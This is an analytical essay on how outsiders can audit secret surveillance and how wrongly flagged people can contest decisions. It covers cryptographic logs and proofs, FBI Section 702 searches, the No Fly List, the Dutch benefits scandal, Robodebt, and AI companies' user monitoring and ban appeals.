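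Feigenbaum and Ford, in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, respond to critics who think governments would misuse such tools. One objection is that a compliant judge could set the limit on a search so high that agencies could decrypt an entire tower dump. Feigenbaum and Ford concede that this reasonably describes how surveillance works now, but they think public pressure could change it. They want public laws and open-source software, with independent experts checking both. Another worry is that officials will hear that one kind of search can protect privacy and conclude that every kind does. Drexler's sketch could be misread in this way, because the experiments on phone records don't show that an AI can reliably recognise a terrorist plot.

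The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a privacy-preserving way to search records would make it easier to argue for keeping records that don't need to exist. Engineers may one day build phone networks that produce much less metadata, but if investigators have come to depend on it, they will resist the change. Feigenbaum and Ford call this "function drag" and accept the risk because they expect governments to search the data anyway. That is sensible when the records already exist, but it is a much weaker reason to make companies create or keep new ones, as Bill C-22 would, because a later government can keep the data, change the rules for searching it and replace the people who hold the keys.

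## How can outsiders check the watchers?

A prosecutor in Brooklyn forged judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest for about a year, until being arrested in 2016. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) cites the case as one reason to let the public check secret surveillance orders. The law already forbade this eavesdropping, but a secret court order is hard to tell from one that no court issued. Someone outside the operation therefore needs a way to compare what officials did with what they were allowed to do.

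### Six conditions

In practice, auditability takes six things, and an outsider can test for each of them.

| Condition | How to test it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules, fixed in advance | Ask for the dated text that applied on the day of a particular search | Operators can adjust the rule to fit what they did |
| A complete record of searches, with reasons | Run some test searches and look for them in the record | An auditor can't distinguish an investigation from curiosity |
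| A record that the operator can't alter unseen | Compare it with a fingerprint published earlier | The worst entries can disappear before the auditor arrives |
| An auditor with access and independence | Find out who appoints, pays and can dismiss the auditor, and which files are closed to them | The auditor sees only a selection, or keeps quiet |
| Published totals | Compare them with somebody else's count | A rare power can become routine without the public noticing |
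| Consequences for breaches | Look at what happened after the last one | Operators learn that breaking the rules costs nothing |

The FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, show the value of written reasons. Judges approved the applications, but an inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. The inspector general could count the errors because FBI agents had put their claims in writing and sworn to them. Some people conclude from the case that warrants are useless, but Locke Step concludes the opposite in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a Substack post, and that seems right to me.

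### Making changes to a log visible

A log is an obvious way to record searches, but the people who run the system usually also control the log. A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string and gives a completely different string if a single letter changes. (The image hashes used to find abuse material are different, because they have to survive small changes.)

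1. When an analyst runs a search, the software writes an entry with the time, the search term and the reason.
2. It then hashes that entry together with the previous entry's hash, so that h_n = H(entry_n, h_(n−1)).
3. At regular intervals, the operator publishes the latest hash or gives it to an outsider.
4. An auditor later recalculates the whole chain. If anyone has changed entry 500, its hash will be different, and so will every later hash, including the published one.

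The third step is essential because an operator who keeps the whole chain in-house can rewrite an entry and recalculate everything after it about as quickly as an auditor can check it.

Operators could also show one version of the log to the auditor and another to the public. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes how existing software called Trillian makes this detectable. Trillian arranges the hashes in a tree and signs the hash at the top. If two people compare their signed hashes and find that they come from incompatible logs, they have proof that the operator cheated. The tree also makes it quicker to check a single entry, since proving that it is among a million others takes only about 20 hashes.

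### Proving something about a secret order

If the police published a readable log of their current investigations, the suspects would learn they were being investigated. A cryptographic commitment lets an official publish a record in unreadable form now and prove later what it said. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares it to a lockbox. Nobody can read the message while the box is locked, and the person who put it there can't replace it with another.

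A judge commits to a secret order for the contents of an email account by publishing a hash of the order's text combined with a long random number. Without the random number, a suspect could guess the wording, hash it and see whether it matched. When the order no longer needs to be secret, the judge publishes it with the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the text hasn't changed.

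A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement about the hidden contents is true without revealing them. Suppose a judge has committed to the email address in an order, and the police have committed to the address in their request to the email company. The public wants to know that the two addresses are the same. The proof is easiest to follow with another kind of commitment, called a Pedersen commitment. Each party turns its address into a number m, picks a random number r and publishes C = g^m × h^r. Here g and h are fixed public numbers, and the calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

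1. Anyone can divide the judge's commitment by the police's. If the addresses are the same, g^m cancels out and leaves h^d, where d is the difference between the two random numbers. The police know d, because the judge's secret order includes the judge's random number.
2. The police pick a new random number t and publish h^t.
3. A verifier replies with a random number e.
4. The police publish s = t + e × d.
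5. The verifier checks that h^s equals h^t × (h^d)^e, using the result of the division in place of h^d.

If the addresses differ, a power of g is left over after the division, and the police can't work out a valid s unless they guess e in advance. The random t hides d, so the verifier learns neither d nor the address. A computer usually gets e by hashing the published values, so no verifier has to be present and anyone can check the proof later.

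### A design for American court orders

Frankle and colleagues combine these tools to monitor the orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal such orders, meaning that they keep them from the public, and forbid the company to tell the user. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget many sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order with basic facts such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal. The cryptographic version works as follows:

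1. The judge posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police post a commitment to the request they send to the company, and a proof that it matches a judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the police's commitment, hands over the data, and posts its own commitment and a proof that it supplied what the order covered.
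4. Anyone can check the proofs, and can ask for the order itself once the seal expires.

No judge's entry would have matched the Brooklyn prosecutor's forged orders. But matching a genuine request to its entry reveals which judge approved it and when. To keep that private, the police can prove that the request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders without showing which one.

Judges can also publish totals without revealing their own figures. Each judge splits their figure into twelve random-looking shares that add up to it, and sends one share to each of the twelve regional appeal courts. The courts calculate the national total together. Nobody can recover an individual judge's figure as long as at least one court keeps its shares secret.

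| Task | Result in tests |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Producing a proof | a few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that a request matches a particular order | a few milliseconds |
| Checking that it matches one of 100 orders | 40 milliseconds |
| Checking that it matches one of 1,000 orders | 338 milliseconds |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | under 20 seconds |
| Counting how many judges exceeded some number of orders | tens of minutes in the largest tests |

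These results come from simulated data on a single computer, so a real court system would be slower and messier. But speed is not the main obstacle, since even at two minutes per proof, one computer could have produced proofs for all of Google's 2016 requests in about 39 days.

The prototype's proofs can show that a request names the same account as a court order, but not that the judge had good grounds for approving the order. Setting up the system also requires secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues want several institutions to generate these numbers jointly, which is safe if at least one destroys its part.

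### Letting people check their own records

Hicks and colleagues designed a system called VAMS for cases such as British police requests for phone and internet metadata, which featured in 95 per cent of serious and organised crime cases. At the time, nobody outside the police checked a request before it went to the phone company, though an official auditor looked at the records later. VAMS keeps the auditor but makes the records hard to falsify and lets people look up requests about themselves.

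Each request goes into a shared log under a label that looks random. The person concerned can recalculate the label from identification codes they share with the police and the phone company, and then decrypt the entry. The auditor can read it too. Other people can see that a request exists, but not whom it concerns. This is less suitable for secret investigations, because a suspect could check the log daily. The police would need some way to delay access.

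VAMS also lets the public check the auditor's statistics. In one version, the auditor turns each request into three slips and mixes all the slips together. Each fact about a request appears correctly on two slips and is reversed on the third. If 300 of 1,000 requests were urgent, 1,300 slips would be marked "urgent", with 600 from the urgent requests and 700 from the rest. Anyone can subtract 1,000 to get the correct total, but a single slip doesn't reveal whether a request was urgent. People can also check that the slips from their own records are there.

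VAMS is simpler than Frankle and colleagues' system because it needs no zero-knowledge proofs. It works best when the rules are public and people trust an auditor to read the files. Frankle and colleagues' design is more useful when the public wants its own evidence about files it can't see.

In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) consider a harder case, in which the rule is secret. The government would commit to the rule in advance and later prove that each action complied with it, so officials couldn't invent a rule afterwards to excuse what they had done. But every action would comply with a secret rule that allowed everything, so somebody independent still has to read the rule and decide whether it is acceptable.

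These designs can also contain mistakes. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) examines an earlier system of commitments and proofs. Its designer had checked informally that it would expose a dishonest authority, but later analysis found that it also let anyone falsely accuse an honest one.

### What a log cannot show

Even if every entry in a log is accurate, the log can't reveal a search that nobody recorded. Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone can't guarantee that a log matches real events. If the police posted one request and sent the company another, the company would notice and could tell the judge. If the police and the company worked together, they could post nothing. Hicks and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. A trial judge might catch the omission by asking for the log entry when the data was presented as evidence, but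 much intelligence never reaches a courtroom.

The problem is worse when an agency searches data it already holds, because then there is no company to notice a discrepancy. The best protection is probably to encrypt the database and give the key to another body, whose software logs each time it grants access. Auditors can also start from an intelligence report and look for the search that produced it. Neither method can establish whether the reason an analyst entered for a search was the real one.

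### Who approves, who supervises and who reviews

Somebody has to read the log and be able to act on it. The European Court of Human Rights set out how this should work in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about British bulk interception. The court allowed the practice but required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning that the authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage.

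Before interception starts, a body independent of the government has to authorise it. This body doesn't have to be a court, but it must know the purpose and which cables or routes the service will probably tap. When analysts search for a particular person, they must record why, and somebody else in the agency must approve the search term before they use it. An independent supervisor has to check the whole process while it is running, using detailed records from each stage. Afterwards, an independent body must be able to review what happened and order a remedy.

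Britain did well on supervision and later review. It had an independent commissioner who inspected the agencies and published reports, and a tribunal that heard complaints from anyone who suspected interception. It failed on authorisation because a government minister approved the warrants, applications didn't have to include the categories of search terms, and nobody had to approve search terms linked to particular people before they were used. British law now also requires a judicial commissioner to approve the minister's warrants.

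The oversight described in the judgment fills a gap in the cryptographic designs, because a commissioner can ask whether a search was justified, which no cryptographic proof can show. But the Court also relied on the commissioner and the tribunal having access to accurate records, which the cryptography helps to guarantee.

### The FBI's searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a good test of all six conditions because its oversight is unusually elaborate. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that the programme had 349,823 foreign targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the message goes into the programme's database, and the FBI can search for that American by name or email address without a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court,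 which meets in secret, approves the categories of collection and the search rules once a year, but not individual targets or searches.

FBI agents used to break the search rules on a very large scale. Justice Department lawyers found the violations by examining the FBI's own search records, and reported them to the court. According to Locke Step, the court counted more than 278,000 improper searches in an opinion written in April 2022 and released a year later. These included searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign.

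In this case the log worked because it recorded the searches and somebody outside the FBI read it. But the reviewers were in the same department as the FBI, and the public had to wait another year for the court's findings.

The FBI then changed its software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, instead of getting it by default. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures into law. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, shows how the number of searches for Americans changed:

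| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures include both proper and improper searches, so they aren't comparable with the 278,000. ODNI attributes the low recent figures largely to better controls and more careful agents. The Record reports that the FBI gave congressional leaders no explanation for the 34 per cent rise in 2025.

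The FBI's director, Kash Patel, says more than 99 per cent of its searches now comply with the rules. If that is right for 2025, fewer than 75 of that year's searches were improper, which would be an impressive change. However, both the total and the compliance rate cover only what the FBI records as a search.

In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts pull Americans' messages out of intercepted data. Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, an excerpt from a WIRED report, says analysts did this without the approvals, written justifications or records the law requires. Little else is public. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, explains that staff could run a broad search and then narrow the results to a particular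 person. Nobody logged the second step as a search, so it was left out of both the audits and the annual count.

A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because nobody altered any entries. The rules needed to define a search by what the analyst gets to see, whichever tool they use. The consequences were also weak. The court approved another year of surveillance anyway, and the government missed its own 13 September deadline for reviewing the ruling for release. Two senators, Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff, demanded an explanation.

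There are now fewer people to find such problems. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had reviewed the NSA's phone records programme in 2014. This left one member, too few for the board to open an investigation or issue a report in its own name. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) reports that in 2025 the FBI also closed an office that monitored Section 702 abuses. Patel says that the FBI now runs a "continuous double audit" of its searches, which may be thorough but is conducted by the FBI itself.

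Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, calls Section 702 the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance programme and says he has seen no evidence of abuse. He has access to classified information that critics lack. But the absence of evidence is less reassuring now that the government has weakened the bodies that used to look for it.

### An expired law and a continuing programme

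Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The Senate had voted 52 to 47 against taking up a renewal, and the House then rejected a three-week extension by 218 to 198. But the surveillance court had approved the programme in March for one year, and the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the date as 17 March 2027, based on a calculation by the Brennan Center for Justice. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told Congress in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

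Intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law by 9 December, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. In early December, Congress hadn't done so. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill, because members would get no separate vote on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans.

Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes the renewal bill that the House passed in April. The bill would renew Section 702 until April 2029, have ODNI review every FBI search for an American each month, and make it a crime to knowingly break the search rules. At the 2025 rate, ODNI would review about 620 searches a month. This is feasible, and better than checking a sample. But ODNI, like the FBI, is part of the executive branch, and it couldn't review searches that nobody had logged.

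A warrant requirement would make a judge approve each search beforehand. The government argues that it doesn't need a warrant because it collected the messages lawfully, but not all American courts have agreed. According to Locke Step, a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that searching the database raises a constitutional question separate from collecting the messages, and a judge in Brooklyn later found that the FBI's warrantless searches for one US resident's messages had violated the Fourth Amendment.

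Under the European standard in *Big Brother Watch*, approval by someone else inside the agency could be enough for a search term, so a warrant would go further than the standard requires at this stage. A warrant would also make it much harder to claim that a search had a proper reason when nobody had written one down. But it would cover only Americans, and most of the people whose messages the programme collects live outside the United States.

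### Do AI companies meet the conditions?

Like the FBI, OpenAI and Anthropic search data they already hold, so an employee who opens a user's conversation doesn't have to ask another organisation for it. Judging by what they have published, neither company fully meets any of the six conditions.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules, fixed in advance | Partly met: it publishes a threshold for referrals, but not the detailed criteria | Partly met: it publishes two standards that differ |
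| A complete record of searches, with reasons | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| A record that the company can't alter unseen | No public sign of one | No public sign of one |
| An auditor with access and independence | None announced for user monitoring | None announced for user monitoring |
| Published totals | Partly met: it publishes referrals and government requests, but no error rates | Partly met: it publishes government requests, but not its own referrals |
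| Consequences for breaches | No specific penalty for wrongly reading or reporting a chat | No specific penalty for wrongly reading or reporting a chat |

The embedded evaluators that both companies promised in September would mainly examine models, but they could also be asked to check how staff treat users' data. OpenAI could face serious consequences from the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, but for failing to report a user. That gives it the same incentive as a bank to report too many people.

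Some of this would be easy to fix. The company's software could use a hash chain to log each time an employee opens a conversation and why, and the company could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day. It could also publish a cryptographic commitment to its confidential referral criteria whenever they change. An auditor could then establish, for example, which version applied to Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without the company publishing the criteria.

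Referrals to the police are easier to audit than other searches, because the police also have a record of them. If police forces published how many they received from each company, anyone could compare that number with the company's own count. There is no second record of the conversations that employees read but don't report. An auditor would have to sample those from the company's log, and check that employees couldn't open a chat without it being logged.

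### Would audits help offenders?

Operators often object that offenders will learn from anything an audit reveals, and they are partly right. If OpenAI published the phrases that trigger its filters, people planning violence could avoid them. Even a bare ledger entry can alert offenders. Frankle and colleagues point out that in an area with little crime, a gang might notice that the local judge had just approved surveillance and change its behaviour.

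They propose publishing less where that risk is real. A judge can use a signature that shows only that an entry came from some court in the region, and can leave out everything except the date the seal expires. Statistics can cover the whole country instead of one district. These changes weaken the public's check but don't affect an auditor who can read the full file. An auditor might also leak information, but that is a reason for security vetting rather than for having no auditor.

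Most of the information that the six conditions require to be public is of little use to an offender. Publishing the figure of 278,000 improper searches didn't reveal any foreign targets, and nobody can learn how to get past a filter from its false-positive rate. Secrecy is easier to justify for the technical details of a search tool than for the fact that analysts used it without permission. The government released the 2022 opinion with the sensitive passages blacked out, and it could do the same with the ruling on the filters.

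## What can a wrongly flagged person do?

An audit can reveal that a monitoring system makes many mistakes without helping any of the people it has wrongly flagged. Each of them needs to get one particular decision reversed. For that, seven things have to be in place:

1. The person receives notice of the decision and of how to challenge it.
2. The reasons are specific enough to answer. Nobody can rebut "you broke our rules on violence", but a playwright can rebut "on 3 May you described an attack on a school".
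3. The person can see the evidence, or somebody who has seen it argues on their behalf.
4. Whoever decides the appeal had no part in the first decision and doesn't work for the people who made it.
5. The answer has to arrive by a deadline.
6. The harm stops, or at least shrinks, during the appeal.
7. If the appeal succeeds, the operator repairs the damage. This includes correcting its own records and getting everyone who received the data to delete or correct their copies.

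An outsider can test most of these by following a few appeals from start to finish. One missing item can make the others useless, and small obstacles add up. If nine in ten people got past each of seven obstacles, fewer than half would get past all of them. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) proposes a single score based on more than twenty measurable criteria. The score could help compare systems, but a system that never tells people about its decisions should get a zero, even if its appeal form is good.

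Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, distinguish between rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance how people complain and when they must get an answer. A standard gives them only a right to contest the decision and leaves the details for later. Standards adapt more easily to new technology, but an operator that fills in the details can make the procedure as slow as it likes.

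Operators have to prepare for challenges before the system flags anyone. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises research on "contestable AI by design", including Marco Almada's proposal that people should be able to challenge a system's assumptions while engineers are still building it. For a filter that looks for violent messages, contestable design would mean recording which message triggered each flag, which rule it broke, and everyone who received the data. An operator who waits for the first complaint may find that this information no longer exists.

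### Explanations and evidence

A person who is told "your risk score was 0.73" knows the reason for a decision but can't check it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, uses this example to argue that people need access to evidence as well as explanations. He collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. People with at least some access to the evidence won 101 of 109 cases, and people without it won 1 of 11. Plaintiffs with full access still lost six cases against online platforms because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from many lawsuits.

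The contrast between 101 of 109 and 1 of 11 probably exaggerates the value of access. People with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence and to keep going until they win. Stewart also coded all the cases himself. In borderline cases, he counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases can often do. He says the figures don't show that access causes success.

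Stewart wants people to be able to change one input and see whether the decision changes. This would work well for a loan applicant who suspects the bank got their income wrong. In safety monitoring, a would-be attacker could use the same test to find wording that gets past the filter, so an independent reviewer or a licensed representative should run it instead.

People who can't see the whole system can't be expected to prove that it made a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) suggests that evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to trigger a review. The operator would then have to justify the decision.

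### The No Fly List

The US No Fly List bars people from commercial flights to, from or over the United States. It listed more than 20,000 people in 2014, according to media reports cited by the ACLU of Southern California. In *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (2014), also known as *Latif v. Holder*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon described how the list worked.

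Government agencies nominated people for the FBI's terrorist watchlist, which includes the No Fly List. The FBI's screening centre generally accepted a nomination if there was "reasonable suspicion", based on specific facts, that the person was a known or suspected terrorist. The No Fly List had further criteria, which the government kept secret. Nobody told the people on it, so they typically found out at the airport.

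Ayman Latif, a former Marine living in Egypt, couldn't board a flight home in April 2010. He missed medical evaluations in the United States, and his disability benefits fell from $899 a month to nothing. Raymond Knaeble, an Army veteran, lost a job offer in Qatar for a similar reason and took 12 days to get home from Colombia by other means. (The government didn't contest these accounts for the purposes of the ruling.)

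Travellers could complain to the Department of Homeland Security through its redress programme, DHS TRIP:

1. The traveller filled in a form and sent proof of identity.
2. If the name matched or nearly matched an entry on the watchlist, the screening centre checked whether it was the same person and whether the entry should stay. It consulted the agency that had made the nomination.
3. The department wrote back that it had finished its review. It neither confirmed nor denied that the traveller was on a list, and it gave no assurance about future flights.
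4. Some travellers could then go to a federal appeals court. The government gave the judges its file, but the traveller could see only the papers they had submitted themselves.

This procedure could help a person who only shared a name with a suspect, because a birth certificate might show that they were two different people. It was close to useless for someone the government had listed because of a false tip, since that person didn't know what to deny.

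In June 2014 Judge Anna Brown ruled in favour of Latif, Knaeble and 11 other US citizens. She called the procedures "wholly ineffective", as Courthouse News reported, and held that they violated the constitutional right to due process. She left it to the government to design new ones. By October, more than four years after the lawsuit began, the government had told seven of the thirteen, including Latif, that they were not on the list.

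The others received written reasons and could reply in writing. They wanted a hearing before a neutral fact-finder, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Brown ruled in 2016 that due process didn't require one, and an appeals court upheld the revised system in 2019. The new procedure clearly improved notice and reasons, but it did much less to improve access to secret evidence or the independence of the decision-maker. People generally still can't fly while they wait. The government let Latif fly home on a "one-time waiver", which suggests it could reduce the harm for others too, perhaps by letting them fly after a thorough search.

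The government can also try to end a lawsuit by taking the plaintiff off the list, as it did with Yonas Fikre. He alleges that FBI agents questioned him about a mosque he had attended in Portland, Oregon. He also alleges, according to the Supreme Court's summary quoted by National Review, that they threatened to keep him on the list unless he became an informant. After he sued, the government removed him in 2016 and argued that there was nothing left to decide.

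The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The government had promised not to relist Fikre based on "currently available information", but the promise didn't rule out relisting him if he went back to the mosque or again refused to inform. Howe (2024) explains in *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward* that a defendant who stops the disputed conduct during a lawsuit has a "formidable burden" to show that it won't happen again.

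Fikre won only the right to continue his lawsuit. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Brett Kavanaugh, added that the ruling does not require the government to disclose classified information. But agencies can no longer count on ending such a case just by removing the person's name from the list, so the case might still lead to a judgment that helps others on it.

### Two errors that lasted for years

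Between about 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits. An early official estimate was about 26,000, and the government has since recognised well over 30,000. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model's inputs included whether applicants were Dutch nationals, and the country's data protection authority later found this unlawful and discriminatory. The staff didn't know why the model had picked a particular family.

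A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead the tax authority to demand repayment of a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Many parents appealed, but the tax authority withheld parts of their files, and until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted its view that the law required full repayment. For years, the judges' independence from the tax authority didn't help parents, because the judges applied a harsh reading of the law to incomplete evidence.

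The authority also kept a separate list of about 270,000 people with suspected links to fraud, most of whom did not know they were on it. It shared some of this information with other public bodies. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and offered victims at least €30,000 each. More than 1,000 children from affected families went into care, though not necessarily because of the debts.

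Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, rested on a simpler error. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would record A$1,000 of income for every fortnight, including those on benefits, and the agency would demand some of the benefits back.

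The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. Those people had to disprove the debts themselves, often with payslips from years earlier. Some won at a tribunal, where members ruled in 2017 that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. But those decisions were unpublished and weren't binding in other cases, and the agency neither appealed nor changed its method. When Madeleine Masterton took the government to court in 2019, the agency reduced her debt to zero and argued that her case was over, much as the FBI did with Fikre. The government didn't concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

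Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) explains why ordinary appeals deal badly with this kind of mistake. American courts decide how much procedure someone is owed by weighing the person's interest, the likely gain in accuracy and the cost to the government. In an invented example, an expert charges $50,000 to examine a program in a dispute over a $2,000 debt, which looks far too expensive. But if the same fault affects 400,000 people, the examination costs 12.5 cents per person. Citron therefore wants courts to count everyone who would benefit from the correction.

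The same reasoning applies after an appeal succeeds. If a user shows that an AI company's filter mistook a song lyric for a threat, the company should look for everyone else it flagged over that lyric.

### When notice could warn an attacker

Suppose the police are watching a man who may be building a bomb. A letter inviting him to contest their suspicions would let him hide the evidence or attack sooner. Governments have three main ways to deal with this problem.

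| Approach | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed notice | The person learns of the monitoring once the danger has passed | The chance to correct a mistake before it does harm |
| Security-cleared advocate | A lawyer sees the secret evidence and argues for the person | Free discussion between the lawyer and the client |
| Review without notice | An independent body checks the file itself | The person's own explanation |

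Delayed notice suits investigations that come to an end. Under American federal law, a judge must ensure that the people named in a wiretap order are notified within 90 days after it ends, but can postpone this for good cause. Without such a deadline, the delay can easily become permanent, as it has with many sealed court orders. Delayed notice also doesn't help someone like Latif, whose problem begins when the airline turns him away.

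Britain introduced security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security. They can test whether an informant is reliable, or argue that the government should disclose more. But after seeing the secret evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the person they are defending. If the evidence is that he met a bomb-maker in Karachi on a certain day, they can't ask him where he was that day. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that suspects facing detention must know enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions.

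Review without notice is the easiest to keep secret. EU law lets a data protection authority check a police file on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it, and tell them only that it has made the necessary checks. Citron discusses a proposal for a board with security clearance to examine the No Fly List for both people wrongly flagged and people missed. She suspected that officials would study the software if it missed a terrorist but probably not if it flagged a four-year-old. A board could find patterns in these errors, but only the flagged person may know that a threatening paragraph comes from a novel.

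These approaches work better together. An independent reviewer can look at the file immediately, an advocate can take over if the restrictions continue, and the person can get notice once the police have ruled them out. Notice at that point doesn't tip off a suspect, although it may still reveal something about how the police found the person. Where most flagged people are innocent, permanent secrecy mainly keeps innocent people from learning what happened to them. A judge, not the agency that made the mistake, should decide whether to keep delaying notice.

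### When human review is only nominal

An appeal to a human achieves little if that person sees only the computer's conclusion, has a minute for each case or lacks the authority to change the result. Even a conscientious reviewer may trust the computer too much. Citron warned that this automation bias could make an impartial hearing "illusory", because courts look for a reviewer's personal connections, not for overreliance on software. She proposed training hearing officers about the bias and requiring them to explain in writing why they relied on the computer.

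The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores that banks used to decide whether to lend. The Court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the banks relied on it heavily. Companies therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces.

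Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This is a good reason not to let officials overrule accurate software on a hunch, but a weaker objection to appeals, where the reviewer can receive information the software never had, such as the rest of the novel a flagged passage came from.

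An auditor can test whether a review is genuine by giving reviewers some cases with known answers. If they approve nearly all the wrong decisions among them, they aren't really reviewing. The share of appeals that succeed is less informative by itself, because a low share could mean either that the first decisions were good or that nobody read the appeals.

### Appeals against account bans

Users banned by Anthropic can appeal through a form on its website. According to *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company's Safeguards team reviews the appeal, and banned users can still delete their accounts and export at least some of their data. The page gives no deadline for a reply and says replies are taking longer than usual. The same team designs the detection systems, so the appeal isn't independent in the sense of the fourth criterion. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends a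 structurally separate appeal unit, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator for people who are still dissatisfied.

Anthropic publishes figures on its appeals. Most of those used here come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025 and 2026 editions of its *System Trust and Reporting*. The figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign for banned users, which copied them from the company's site.

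| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. The company may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them. The mix of bans may also have changed, because its 2026 description explicitly includes violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, while earlier descriptions mentioned only its usage policy.

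The number of wrongful bans is even harder to estimate. If people who didn't appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, the 2026 total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably much too high, since many banned accounts may belong to spammers who open another one instead of appealing. But 42,000 is probably too low, because some innocent people don't appeal and others lose appeals they should have won.

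Reviewing this many appeals carefully also takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes per appeal, 398,000 appeals in six months would require about 64 people working full time. Anthropic doesn't say how many reviewers it has or how long they spend on a case. It also doesn't give separate figures for bans over violence, where a mistake is most likely to lead to a police visit.

OpenAI's main transparency page has no totals for bans or appeals. The company reports complaints from EU users in separate data files, as EU law requires.

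### What European law adds

Three EU laws give people rights that could help after a wrongful ban, though each has a large gap.

| Law | Main rights | Applies from | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | To learn what data a company holds and who received it; to get human intervention in, and contest, certain fully automated decisions | 25 May 2018 | The right to contest doesn't cover decisions that a human really made |
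| Digital Services Act (DSA) | To get reasons for a ban, complain to the platform and go to an outside dispute body | 17 February 2024 | It may not cover private chats |
| AI Act | To get an explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision | 2 August 2026, but most duties for the relevant systems start on 2 December 2027 | The list of high-risk uses doesn't include a chatbot company's ordinary account bans |

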